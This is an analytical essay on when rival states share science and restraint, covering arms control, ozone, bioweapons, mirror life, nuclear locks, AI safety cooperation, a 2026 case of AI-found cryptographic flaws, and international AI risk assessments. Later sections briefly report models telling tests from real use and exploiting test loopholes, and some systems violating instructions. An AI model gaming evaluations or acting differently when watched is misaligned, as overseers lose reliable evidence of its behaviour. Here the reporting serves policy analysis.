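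One of the community's main ideas was that defences against missiles could make both sides less safe. Suppose two states have 1,000 missiles each, and either could destroy 900 of the other's by striking first. The remaining 100 would be enough to devastate the attacker, so it has good reason not to strike. If the attacker also had 100 interceptors, each able to stop one missile, they would be nearly useless against a full attack by 1,000 missiles but could stop the whole retaliation. In a crisis, each state would then have more reason to fear a first strike and to launch one.

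American strategists and scientists worked out this argument around 1960. They put it to Soviet scientists at the Pugwash conferences, unofficial international meetings about the dangers of nuclear weapons, and in smaller groups. At a summit in June 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, put it to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, who was indignant at the idea that a country should not defend its own people. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the two countries limited themselves to two defended sites each, with at most 100 interceptors per site. In 1974 they cut the limit to one site each.

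The sequence fits Adler's account, but also ordinary bargaining. In June 1968, days after the US Senate voted to fund a missile defence system, the Soviet government announced that it was ready for talks. It may have been moved more by fear of losing a race in defences than by belief in the theory. The systems of the time were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them with decoys or extra warheads, so neither side gave up much by limiting them.

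Soviet conduct after the treaty suggests that Soviet leaders accepted the American theory only partly, if at all. The Soviet Union kept its missile defences around Moscow and built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, which it admitted in 1989 had violated the treaty. The United States withdrew in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from countries other than Russia. The American theory probably shaped the treaty's terms by making defences seem worth limiting, but each side's fear of the other's programme better explains when they agreed.

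### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans, refrigerators and foams, could damage the layer of ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. High in the atmosphere, sunlight breaks CFCs apart and releases chlorine. Two reactions follow:

1. Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone and destroys it.
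2. ClO + O → Cl + O₂. The chlorine gives up that oxygen atom and is free to start again.

Chlorine from CFCs is not used up when it destroys ozone, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. By the mid-1980s, a joint assessment by atmospheric scientists from several countries supported this chemistry, although they still disagreed about how much ozone would disappear and how soon. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss over Antarctica. Nobody had proved its cause when two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 and agreed to cut CFCs by half over roughly the next decade. Haas counts ozone among the cases where experts both framed the problem and identified specific policies.

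The rival explanation is that the Montreal Protocol suited industry and the United States. DuPont, the American company that was the world's largest CFC producer, was well placed to develop substitutes, and a ban would force customers to buy them. In the late 1980s, the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits of about $3.6 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer over many decades. It estimated the American benefit at about $1.4 trillion even if no other country acted, so the United States had reason to cut CFCs on its own.

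But without the chemistry, nobody could have estimated how many cancers the treaty would prevent, so the interest that supposedly explains the treaty came partly from the science. DuPont's behaviour also suggests that the science mattered. On 4 March 1988, its chairman told three US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. On 15 March, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone had also declined over the populated northern hemisphere. On 24 March, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs. The substitutes had not become cheaper in those three weeks, although the company may also have seen that tighter regulation was coming.

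European governments read the same assessments, but several had resisted deep cuts before 1987 to protect their large CFC exporters. Industry interests therefore help explain why countries disagreed at a given moment, but most countries moved in the same direction over time, which the science helps explain.

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to end CFC production altogether and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Restrictions on trade with non-members gave other countries another reason to join. Air samples showed that emissions of one banned CFC rose unexpectedly after 2012. Scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions later fell. Shared science has been less effective where restraint costs more, as with the fossil fuel emissions that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change assesses.

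### A treaty broken in secret

Governments also had an agreed expert account of biological weapons. In 1969 the UN Secretary-General published a report by specialists from 14 countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, who warned unanimously that the effects of such weapons could be vast and impossible to confine. President Nixon renounced biological weapons that November. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in 1975, bans developing, producing and stockpiling them but has no inspectors.

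The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and served as one of its three depositaries, but greatly expanded its own weapons programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. Soviet doctors were still giving American scientists that explanation in 1988, and some of the scientists found it plausible. Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

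Scientists had helped to bring it about. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading Soviet biochemist, urged the country's leaders to use new genetic methods for weapons. This resembles the first three of Haas's steps: leaders were unsure what a new science meant, an expert explained it, and an institution formed around his advice. But his advice served a different aim from that of the UN's specialists.

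The breach has two plausible explanations. Some Soviet officials seem to have thought that the United States was secretly continuing its own programme, in which case the two sides shared an understanding of the weapons but misunderstood each other. Or the leadership may have believed the American renunciation and seen an advantage in being the only great power with such weapons. Either way, agreement on how terrible the weapons were did not prevent the breach, and warnings about a weapon's power can make military planners want it.

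The United States gave up its biological weapons programme, but it had little to lose by doing so because it had a large nuclear arsenal. American advisers doubted that biological weapons had much military value and worried that poorer states might copy them.

### Mirror bacteria

The most recent case concerns mirror bacteria, which are still hypothetical. Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed parts and their DNA from right-handed ones, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. In a brief published by the United Nations University, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board rates the risk from mirror molecules as low but the risk from self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". Mirror cells might resist important natural barriers and predators and spread through the environment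 or human populations.

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, China, Japan, India, Singapore and Brazil published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Three of them were at Chinese institutions and none at a Russian one, though Kommersant's *Опасность зеркальной жизни?* (2026) has since reported to Russian readers on scientists' appeals against making the bacteria. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), leading scientists in China, the United States and Europe now agree that nobody should create these organisms, including several who had previously pursued that goal. They come closer than anyone in the earlier cases to what Haas expects of an epistemic community, because they gave up their own ambition when they saw the danger.

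Many meetings followed. ORF Middle East, a think tank, lists events hosted by the University of Manchester, the US National Academies, the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the UK government's science office. The University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'* describes another meeting in Washington in October 2025, where participants also discussed how to involve the public.

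Scientists' warnings about mirror life have produced few rules so far. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* mentions a statement signed at a biotechnology conference in 2025, which opposes creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's public research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that could be misused. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, June 2026) reported that scientists were still pressing for a ban or heavy restrictions. A month later, *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) noted that prevention was proving difficult despite near-universal agreement among experts. As of late 2026, there appears to be no binding international ban.

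One difficulty is deciding which mirror-life research to restrict, since a rule that covered every mirror molecule would stop useful work. A note from an expert roundtable, published by the UK government (2025) but not a statement of its policy, distinguishes mirror molecules from anything that can copy itself. It suggests limiting the length of mirror DNA, so that researchers could still make short strands for medicine but not a whole genome. WHO (2026) warns that mirror genomes and mirror proteomes (full sets of proteins) could be key steps towards mirror life. A rule that applied only to living mirror cells would therefore come very late.

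Experts also disagree about what the world would give up by not developing mirror organisms. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, they have no practical benefit. The UK government note says that the organisms could in principle produce mirror drugs in quantities that chemists cannot yet make, and calls this a key motivation for developing them. If mirror drugs succeed and chemists still can't make enough of them, the world will give up more by not developing the organisms.

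The blog post *Mirror Life* objects to the alarm itself, arguing that scientists have repeatedly called for bans on new biology, that the disasters never arrived, and that the benefits did. This is a fair argument against banning all mirror research, which the British roundtable also opposed, but a weaker one against banning only the organisms. Researchers took precautions after some of the earlier alarms, so the lack of disasters doesn't show that the precautions were unnecessary. A disaster caused by mirror organisms might also be impossible to reverse.

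### Comparing the cases

The cases differ in what restraint cost, how easily others could see a violation, and who stood to gain from one.

| Case | Cost of restraint | Visibility of violations | Who could gain by cheating | What states did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the air | Low, since tests could move underground | High | A state developing very large weapons | Banned them in 1963 |
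| Nuclear tests underground | High for weapons laboratories | Thought low for small tests | A state whose rival had stopped testing | Left them out of the 1963 treaty |
| Missile defence | Moderate | High, because satellites can see large radars | A state that wanted protection from retaliation | Limited it in 1972 |
| CFCs | Low compared with the harm | High, after some delay | Factories avoiding dearer substitutes | Phased them out |
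| Biological weapons | Low for the United States, apparently high in Soviet eyes | Very low | A state whose rivals had disarmed | Signed a ban, which the Soviet Union broke |
| Mirror bacteria | Low now, but disputed | Probably low | Few, perhaps a drug producer | Funding guidance, no known binding ban |

Where states held back for many years, violations were fairly easy to detect. Atmospheric and underground nuclear tests make the best comparison, because the governments and many of the scientists were the same and, of the two, the treaty banned only atmospheric tests. Those tests were easier to detect, but banning them also required states to give up little, largely because underground tests remained legal.

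The six cases in the table are too few to separate the effects of the three factors, especially since restraint that requires little sacrifice often coincides with violations that are easy to see. The sample is also biased, because these cases are well known for the prominent part scientists took in them, while cases where experts agreed and governments ignored them are easier to forget. The wider research has a similar weakness. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) found that most studies had focused narrowly on groups of scientists and examined single cases.

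These cases can still be used to test strong claims. The Soviet programme shows that agreement on a danger does not reliably produce restraint. DuPont's reversal makes it hard to argue that science is only ever used to justify decisions already made out of self-interest. But the cases can't show how often shared science changes policy, or whether it would do so for a technology that promised both large profits and military power.

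Mirror bacteria could eventually provide a more informative test, because states would give up little by not making them and violations would probably be hard to detect. NTI warns that nobody might be able to detect an escaped mirror organism, although Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reported in November that detection may now be possible. A secret programme would also offer a state less than the Soviet one seemed to, because an organism that spread as scientists fear would also threaten the country that made it. If governments can't agree on binding limits even for mirror bacteria, the temptation to cheat is probably not the main obstacle.

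## Can rivals share safety methods without sharing dangerous capabilities?

Many precautions work only if somebody teaches them to others, but explaining how to make a technology safe can reveal how to make it work, or where one's own defences are weak. A nuclear power that helps a rival lock its warheads may have to discuss how a warhead fires. An AI company that explains how it tests a model for hacking skill may show others how to bring that skill out. Other precautions, such as agreeing not to make mirror bacteria, don't require a state to explain anything to its rivals.

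Some safety methods also make a technology more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's judgements of its answers. This makes the model safer and also better at its tasks. An older worry is that a rival with accident-proof weapons may feel free to deploy more of them or keep them closer to launch.

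### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link, or PAL, is a lock that stops a nuclear weapon from firing until someone enters a code held by higher commanders. In 1960 members of a congressional committee visited NATO bases in Europe and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than a lone American sentry to prevent their use. President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe in June 1962. The early ones were combination locks or coded switches.

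The United States shared basic designs for its nuclear weapon locks with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, described the locks in a public speech at the University of Michigan, partly so that Soviet officials would hear about them. A Soviet officer who fired without orders could have destroyed an American city, so a lock on his missile also protected Americans. The Soviet Union did later lock its weapons, but its leaders had their own reasons for wanting tight control over their officers, and it is hard to say how much the American information contributed.

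When Chinese weapons scientists showed interest in the coded locks on American nuclear warheads in the 1990s, however, the Clinton administration decided against sharing them. By then engineers had moved the lock deep inside the warhead, where it limited the number of attempts at the code and could disable the weapon if someone tampered with it. Explaining how to protect such a lock requires discussing which parts of a warhead an intruder would try to reach, so a Chinese engineer might also have learned something about defeating an American lock. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos laboratory who had helped to introduce the locks, disagreed with the policy. He told The New York Times in 2007 that any country that acquired nuclear weapons ought to get help with the locks.

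### The weapons laboratories after 1991

American and Russian weapons scientists went much further after the Soviet Union collapsed. The danger had changed. Russia had hundreds of tonnes of plutonium and highly enriched uranium, its guards and scientists often went unpaid, and it had relied on closed cities and a powerful secret police to protect the material. In February 1992 the directors of the two main Russian weapons laboratories visited Los Alamos and Livermore, and the American directors then visited the Russian laboratories.

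The scientists first worked together on physics that interested both sides, such as the very strong magnetic fields that Russian researchers could produce with explosives, and they ran joint experiments in 1993. From 1994 they also worked on protecting nuclear material. American money paid for fences, seals, radiation detectors at exits and computer systems that recorded how much material each building held. An agreement in December 1994 also allowed unclassified exchanges on the safety and security of warheads themselves.

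Each side kept secrets throughout. Russia restricted American visits to its most sensitive buildings, so the Americans sometimes had to accept photographs and reports from Russian staff as evidence that new equipment was in place. The two sides could still cooperate because a detector at a door works the same way whatever is behind it. The cooperation shrank as relations worsened, and most of it ended in 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea.

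Similar work with China was briefer. Hecker (2026), a former director of Los Alamos, writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that China came late to civil nuclear safety and security and was eager to learn. The two countries' weapons laboratories began exchanges in the mid-1990s, but these stopped after a committee of the US House of Representatives accused China in 1999 of stealing American warhead designs. Some contact resumed later. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes Stanford University's work with Chinese agencies between 2014 and 2020 on protecting nuclear and radiological material from terrorists. The US and Chinese governments opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI, which helped to host an unofficial meeting there in July 2026, writes that competition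 between the two countries has derailed official engagement on nuclear security since the centre opened.

### When does a transfer work?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain this uneven record in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), an article in the *European Journal of International Relations*. He argues that both politics and the technology itself matter. A state must want to help a rival, which it does when it fears the rival's accidents more than the rival's strength, but the technology determines how hard it is to help safely.

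He argues that simple safety devices are safer to share than complex ones. If a device is simple, the recipient mostly needs the idea. The leading state can pass it on in a speech or a short briefing, and the recipient's engineers can work out the rest without learning anything about the leader's weapons.

A complex device is harder to share because a full explanation would reveal secrets about the weapon's design. Weapons scientists also need long meetings to pass on the tacit knowledge it depends on, which gives them many chances to say too much. Ding thinks states can share such devices only if their scientists already trust each other from earlier work. Scientists who know each other can tell what the other side needs and what it must not ask, and they can vouch for the project to suspicious officials at home.

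The evidence comes from American dealings with four countries.

| Recipient | What it needed | Earlier ties between scientists | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, early 1960s | Simple locks | Few | Shared the basic idea |
| Russia, 1990s | Complex systems for warheads and nuclear material | Strong and growing | Cooperated for two decades |
| China, 1990s | Modern locks | Recent and fragile | Declined to share them |
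| Pakistan, after 2001 | Modern locks | Weak | Gave training and equipment but withheld the locks |

The Soviet and Chinese cases fit the theory well. Both countries were rivals of the United States and the device had the same purpose, but Washington shared the simple version with the Soviets and withheld the complex one from China. The Russian case suggests that with enough trust, countries can share complex devices too.

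Politics could also explain much of this pattern. Russia in the 1990s was poor, friendly and willing to accept American money, so it was hardly the rival that the Soviet Union had been. The Chinese requests came in the decade after the killings around Tiananmen Square, when any nuclear help to Beijing would have been controversial in Congress. Sharing with Pakistan faced a legal obstacle, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids helping states outside the recognised five to make nuclear weapons, and American lawyers worried that a lock might count as help. Pakistani officers also feared that an American lock would contain a hidden way to switch off their weapons. Even ties between scientists depend partly on politics, since governments decide who may travel. Four cases are too few to separate these explanations. Ding's theory is more convincing about how states share a complex device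 than about why they decide to share it.

### Four areas of AI safety

Bucknall and colleagues carried the question over to AI. They considered four ways in which joint safety research could do harm:

- It could push forward the most capable AI systems in general.
- It could help a rival catch up with the leader.
- It could expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's power grid or computer networks.
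- It could give a partner an opportunity to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against each harm.

| Area | Advances AI in general | Helps a rival catch up | Exposes other secrets | Creates opportunities for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
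| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, meaning written procedures and good practices, are the best candidates for sharing. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident, criteria for judging companies' safety frameworks, and joint reviews of published research. Writing them down gives experts on both sides no new knowledge. Governments could even agree on standards for protecting a model's weights from theft while each company kept its own security arrangements secret. The main danger is political. States and companies have used standards bodies to favour their own products, and a joint review of the science could turn into a contest between national positions.

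Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power went into training it. This carries little risk of spreading capabilities, because both sides can limit the check to facts they agree on beforehand. The Open Skies Treaty, for example, let members fly over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An inspector in a data centre might still learn about its hardware and locks, and a state that helped design the checking method could build in a way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such methods in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

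Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do, and they involve much more overlap between safety and capability. To find out whether a model could help with a cyberattack, testers try to get the best performance out of it, and their techniques may help anyone else do the same. For example, researchers discovered that telling a model to "think step by step" made it much better at many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some reasoning models. A good test of a dangerous skill also gives developers who want a model to have that skill a score to aim for, and tests about germs or chemical weapons contain specialist knowledge. Rivals could more easily work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on ways to tell whether a model saw the test questions during training.

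Infrastructure covers the computers and software that researchers use. Somebody could use a shared computing centre for safety research to train a dangerous model, though the partners would have a better chance of noticing than if it happened on a rival's private machines. Software for running tests is safer to share than the computers or the most sensitive tests.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they left the benefits of cooperation for others to study. Protocols score well because they contain only what both sides already know, but this may also limit their benefits, since a laboratory cannot learn about a new precaution from them. They could still help laboratories that know about a precaution and neglect it, or governments that do not know which practices their rivals accept. But the most valuable thing to share may be a test for a newly discovered danger, which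 is in one of the table's riskier rows.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws a similar conclusion from the history of PALs, suggesting that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China and discussing risk management and incident reporting instead. It also argues that experts need a record of dealing with each other now if governments are to cooperate later. These recommendations are in tension, because the American and Russian laboratories built their trust by doing physics together, and officials who only compare procedures may never develop it. Joint university research might build some of that trust. According to Bucknall and colleagues' figures, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the most frequent foreign partner of American AI safety researchers, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

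### What silence and warnings give away

Rivals can learn even from a state's decision to share nothing. An information hazard is a risk that arises because true information becomes known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named these risks in *Information Hazards* (2011) and distinguished several kinds. Detailed data, such as the genome of a deadly virus, can be hazardous, but so can a general idea without details, or drawing attention to one of the many ideas people already have.

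In 1940, American physicists agreed to hold back papers on uranium fission. An attempt the year before had failed because Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris published anyway. In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited a university library in Voronezh to see how foreign scientists had responded to his discovery about uranium. He found no response, and he saw that leading nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on the subject. He concluded that they were secretly working on a bomb, and that April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet project.

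Flyorov's inference from the gap in the journals was correct, but his letter is weak evidence. Soviet spies had already obtained a British report on the feasibility of a bomb in 1941, so Moscow did not depend on that gap, and historians disagree about how much the letter mattered.

The al-Qaeda case, by contrast, suggests that public warnings about a weapon can draw an enemy's attention to it. After the Taliban fled Kabul in 2001, a Wall Street Journal reporter bought a computer that al-Qaeda had used. It contained a memo from April 1999 in which Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the group's leader, discussed chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that he and his colleagues had become aware of these weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Al-Qaeda later recruited a scientist and set up a laboratory in Afghanistan, though it is not known to have produced a working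 biological weapon.

Flyorov learned from silence and al-Zawahiri from warnings, mostly because they started with different knowledge. Flyorov was an expert who knew what ought to have been in the journals, so he learned nearly as much from a missing paper as from a published one. Al-Zawahiri was a trained surgeon but new to biological weapons, and he took notice of them only because his enemies warned about them. He was attracted by the claim that such weapons were easy to make, which was the least accurate part of the warnings, since even well-funded programmes have often failed. Officials could have asked for better disease surveillance without making that claim.

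Silence also gives less away if it is routine. If physicists in 1940 had kept publishing dull papers about uranium, Flyorov would have had less to notice. A government that never comments on certain kinds of findings reveals little by declining to comment on a new one. This doesn't help with a danger that the public must act on, because someone has to tell them about it.

### The cryptographic weaknesses of 2026

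OpenAI and Anthropic recently faced such a danger in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online data private. Much of the internet relies on methods such as RSA, which is secure only as long as nobody can quickly find the factors of a very large number. A powerful quantum computer could do this, so the US standards agency NIST has published replacements called post-quantum standards, which are based on different mathematical problems.

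AI companies had been publishing some of their attacks on cryptography. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither affected any system in use. On 30 November the company published further work on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some post-quantum methods.

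Other findings did affect systems in use, and the companies handled those differently. On 2 December the US National Security Agency (NSA) told the operators of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Its advisory, partly reproduced in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026), mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies without describing them. Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NSA had also briefed Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical chief confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but said it posed no immediate threat.

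The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. A joint statement on 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), announced no pause. The companies said that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported these to the US government, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and restricted access to the findings. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, and would move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

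The companies separated the defense from the attack. Anyone can adopt the post-quantum standards without knowing how the attack works, in China as easily as in the United States. The standards resemble the simple locks of 1962 in this respect. Such a clean separation is unusual, and it was possible here only because cryptographers had, for another reason, already spent years preparing replacements.

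Other laboratories still learned from the warning that such weaknesses exist and that AI can find them, and the advice to abandon the older methods suggests where to look. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed, narrowed the search further by telling people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves (another widespread method) was affected. The vagueness also caused harm. Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026) report in *The world is not ending* that a week of conflicting warnings unsettled markets before the government and the companies coordinated their statements.

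Foreign governments have a harder decision than the American government because they cannot check the claim. They also remember that the NSA was widely suspected of putting a backdoor into an earlier random-number standard, which NIST withdrew in 2014. In 2025, China began seeking proposals for its own post-quantum standards. Chinese officials could reasonably accept the warning but reject the American replacements, and they would be just as well protected if their own standards are sound.

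The dispute over the pause is about whether to slow the research itself. Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, argued against slowing down in an article published the day before the joint statement, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026). She supports careful disclosure, especially when defenders need time to prepare, but distinguishes it from slowing discovery. People trust a cipher because experts have tried for years to break it and failed. She also thinks nobody can assume that mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a handful of companies. She has a commercial interest in the subject because she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though most cryptographers without such an interest would probably say the same about testing ciphers.

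The companies' experience supports her second point. If two laboratories found such weaknesses separately within months, a third could too. The lag of four to eight months between public American and Chinese models gives defenders a little time, and perhaps more here because the models involved were unreleased. But many organisations will take years to replace their cryptography. The NSA also warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and new standards cannot protect messages they have already copied.

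Pausing work that only makes a known attack faster is reasonable, since each improvement is one more thing that a spy could steal or an employee could leak, and defenders already have enough reason to switch to new standards. The same argument is weak for pausing attempts to break the new standards. Goldwasser writes that the lattice attack Anthropic published in November would need astronomically large quantum computers to threaten deployed systems, and that it does not affect some lattice methods. Defenders need to know such things before they move the world's data to the new standards. If those standards have a serious flaw, a pause would leave it for someone else to find after everyone had moved.

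## Who produces a joint scientific picture of AI risk, and which governments accept it?

Most governments could not check the December warning about cryptography because the companies kept their evidence private. Where research is public, governments can appoint experts from many countries to review it together and write them a formal report, called a scientific assessment. Three such efforts now cover the risks of AI. The experts control the wording in all three, whereas in the older model, the UN's climate panel, governments must agree to every line of the summary.

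### How the climate panel reaches agreement

Two UN agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and 195 governments belong to it. It does no research of its own. An assessment goes through these steps:

1. Governments agree on an outline.
2. Governments and observer organisations nominate scientists, and a bureau elected by the governments picks the authors. The 2021 volume on the physics of climate change had 234.
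3. The authors review published research and write a draft, which other experts criticise. Experts and governments then comment on a second draft. The 2021 volume drew more than 78,000 comments, and the authors had to respond to them.
4. The authors state how sure they are in fixed terms. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. Authors also rate their confidence from very low to very high, according to how good the evidence is and how well it agrees.
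5. Government delegates go through the summary line by line and must all accept each sentence. The authors attend and can refuse wording that the full report does not support.

The fixed terms prevent a common misunderstanding, in which people read the same word as different probabilities. Without them, two ministers could sign a summary that called a disaster "plausible" even if one took that to mean a 1 in 10 chance and the other 1 in 10,000.

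Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dismiss the findings later as foreign opinion. It also creates common knowledge, since every delegation has watched the others agree. But it does not guarantee acceptance. In October 2018 governments approved the summary of the climate panel's report on 1.5 degrees of warming. Two months later, at climate talks in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report and would only "note" it. In January 2026 the United States announced that it was leaving the panel.

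The procedure is slow. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, a full cycle takes six to seven years, and approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. The procedure also discourages bold statements, because any delegation can hold up a sentence. If each of 195 governments had an independent 1 per cent chance of blocking a given sentence, it would have about a 14 per cent chance of surviving (0.99¹⁹⁵). In practice delegations bargain, so most sentences survive, but often in a weaker form. When governments met in Berlin in 2014 to approve a summary, they removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. The figures stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

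### Three efforts on AI

The International AI Safety Report is a shared account of the science of AI risk, which governments requested at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February. More than 100 experts contributed, and a team of over 30 wrote the text under Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist. Twenty-nine countries, the European Union, the UN and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich economies) each nominated an adviser.

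The advisers could comment on the draft but not veto anything, and the writers used their comments "where appropriate". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies also reviewed the draft. The writers make no specific policy recommendations. Britain's AI Security Institute helps to run the project's secretariat, so the project is not entirely separate from government.

Bengio and colleagues found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Tests had also become less reliable because models more often distinguished them from real use or exploited loopholes in them. Twelve companies had published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models, but most risk management measures were still voluntary. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments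 may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof.

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. They came from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the United Nations (2026). Bengio chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The panel first met on 3 March and released a preliminary report on 1 July. Its members presented the report in Geneva on 6 July, at the opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new UN forum open to every government. A fuller report is due in 2027, and the Dialogue will meet again in New York that May.

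Governments argued about how much influence they should have over the panel. A negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries writes in a Council on Foreign Relations article that the bloc wanted governments to give the panel some guidance and have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The panel got full control of its text, but the founding resolution did not settle how the panel should make its rules of procedure.

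The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) represents a "broad consensus", meaning that no member has to endorse every point. It covers seven areas, including economics, education, human rights and security. The members conclude that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it, and that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China has 15 per cent.

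**The Singapore Consensus** began at a scientific meeting that Singapore organised in April 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out the results of a second meeting, held in May 2026. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, all in their own names. They included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group.

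The contributors did not try to agree on how large the risks are. They agreed on what researchers should work on, under four headings:

- assessing risks
- building systems that are safe from the start
- controlling systems after release
- making society better able to withstand failures and misuse

The last became a separate heading in 2026, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention was not enough. New priorities include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, and safeguards that users cannot easily remove from open-weight models. A companion report gives ten principles for managing AI agents, such as granting an agent no more access than its task needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

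Rivals can accept a research agenda fairly easily, because it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model's release or test it longer. Casper and Mindermann themselves note that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents. In those cases, companies lacked a reason to use the methods, and more research will not provide one.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel | Singapore Consensus |
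|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | 2023 summit of governments | UN General Assembly | Singapore |
| Question | What are the emerging risks? | What are the opportunities, risks and impacts? | What should safety researchers study? |
| Who chose the experts | Governments nominated advisers, not the writing team | Secretary-General proposed them and the Assembly appointed them | Organisers brought them together |
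| Control of the text | Chair and writers | Panel members | Writers and contributors |

### Two accounts of losing control

Bengio and colleagues and the UN panel both discuss the danger that people lose control of AI systems, but they describe it quite differently.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | AI operates outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible | Not defined |
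| Severity | Some experts believe that it could lead to human extinction | "Catastrophic outcomes", without details |
| Likelihood | Experts disagree greatly, and some consider it implausible | Grows "significantly" as people let AI act more freely |
| Systems at the time | Early signs of the necessary abilities, but not enough of them | Some already violate instructions, and oversight is inadequate |

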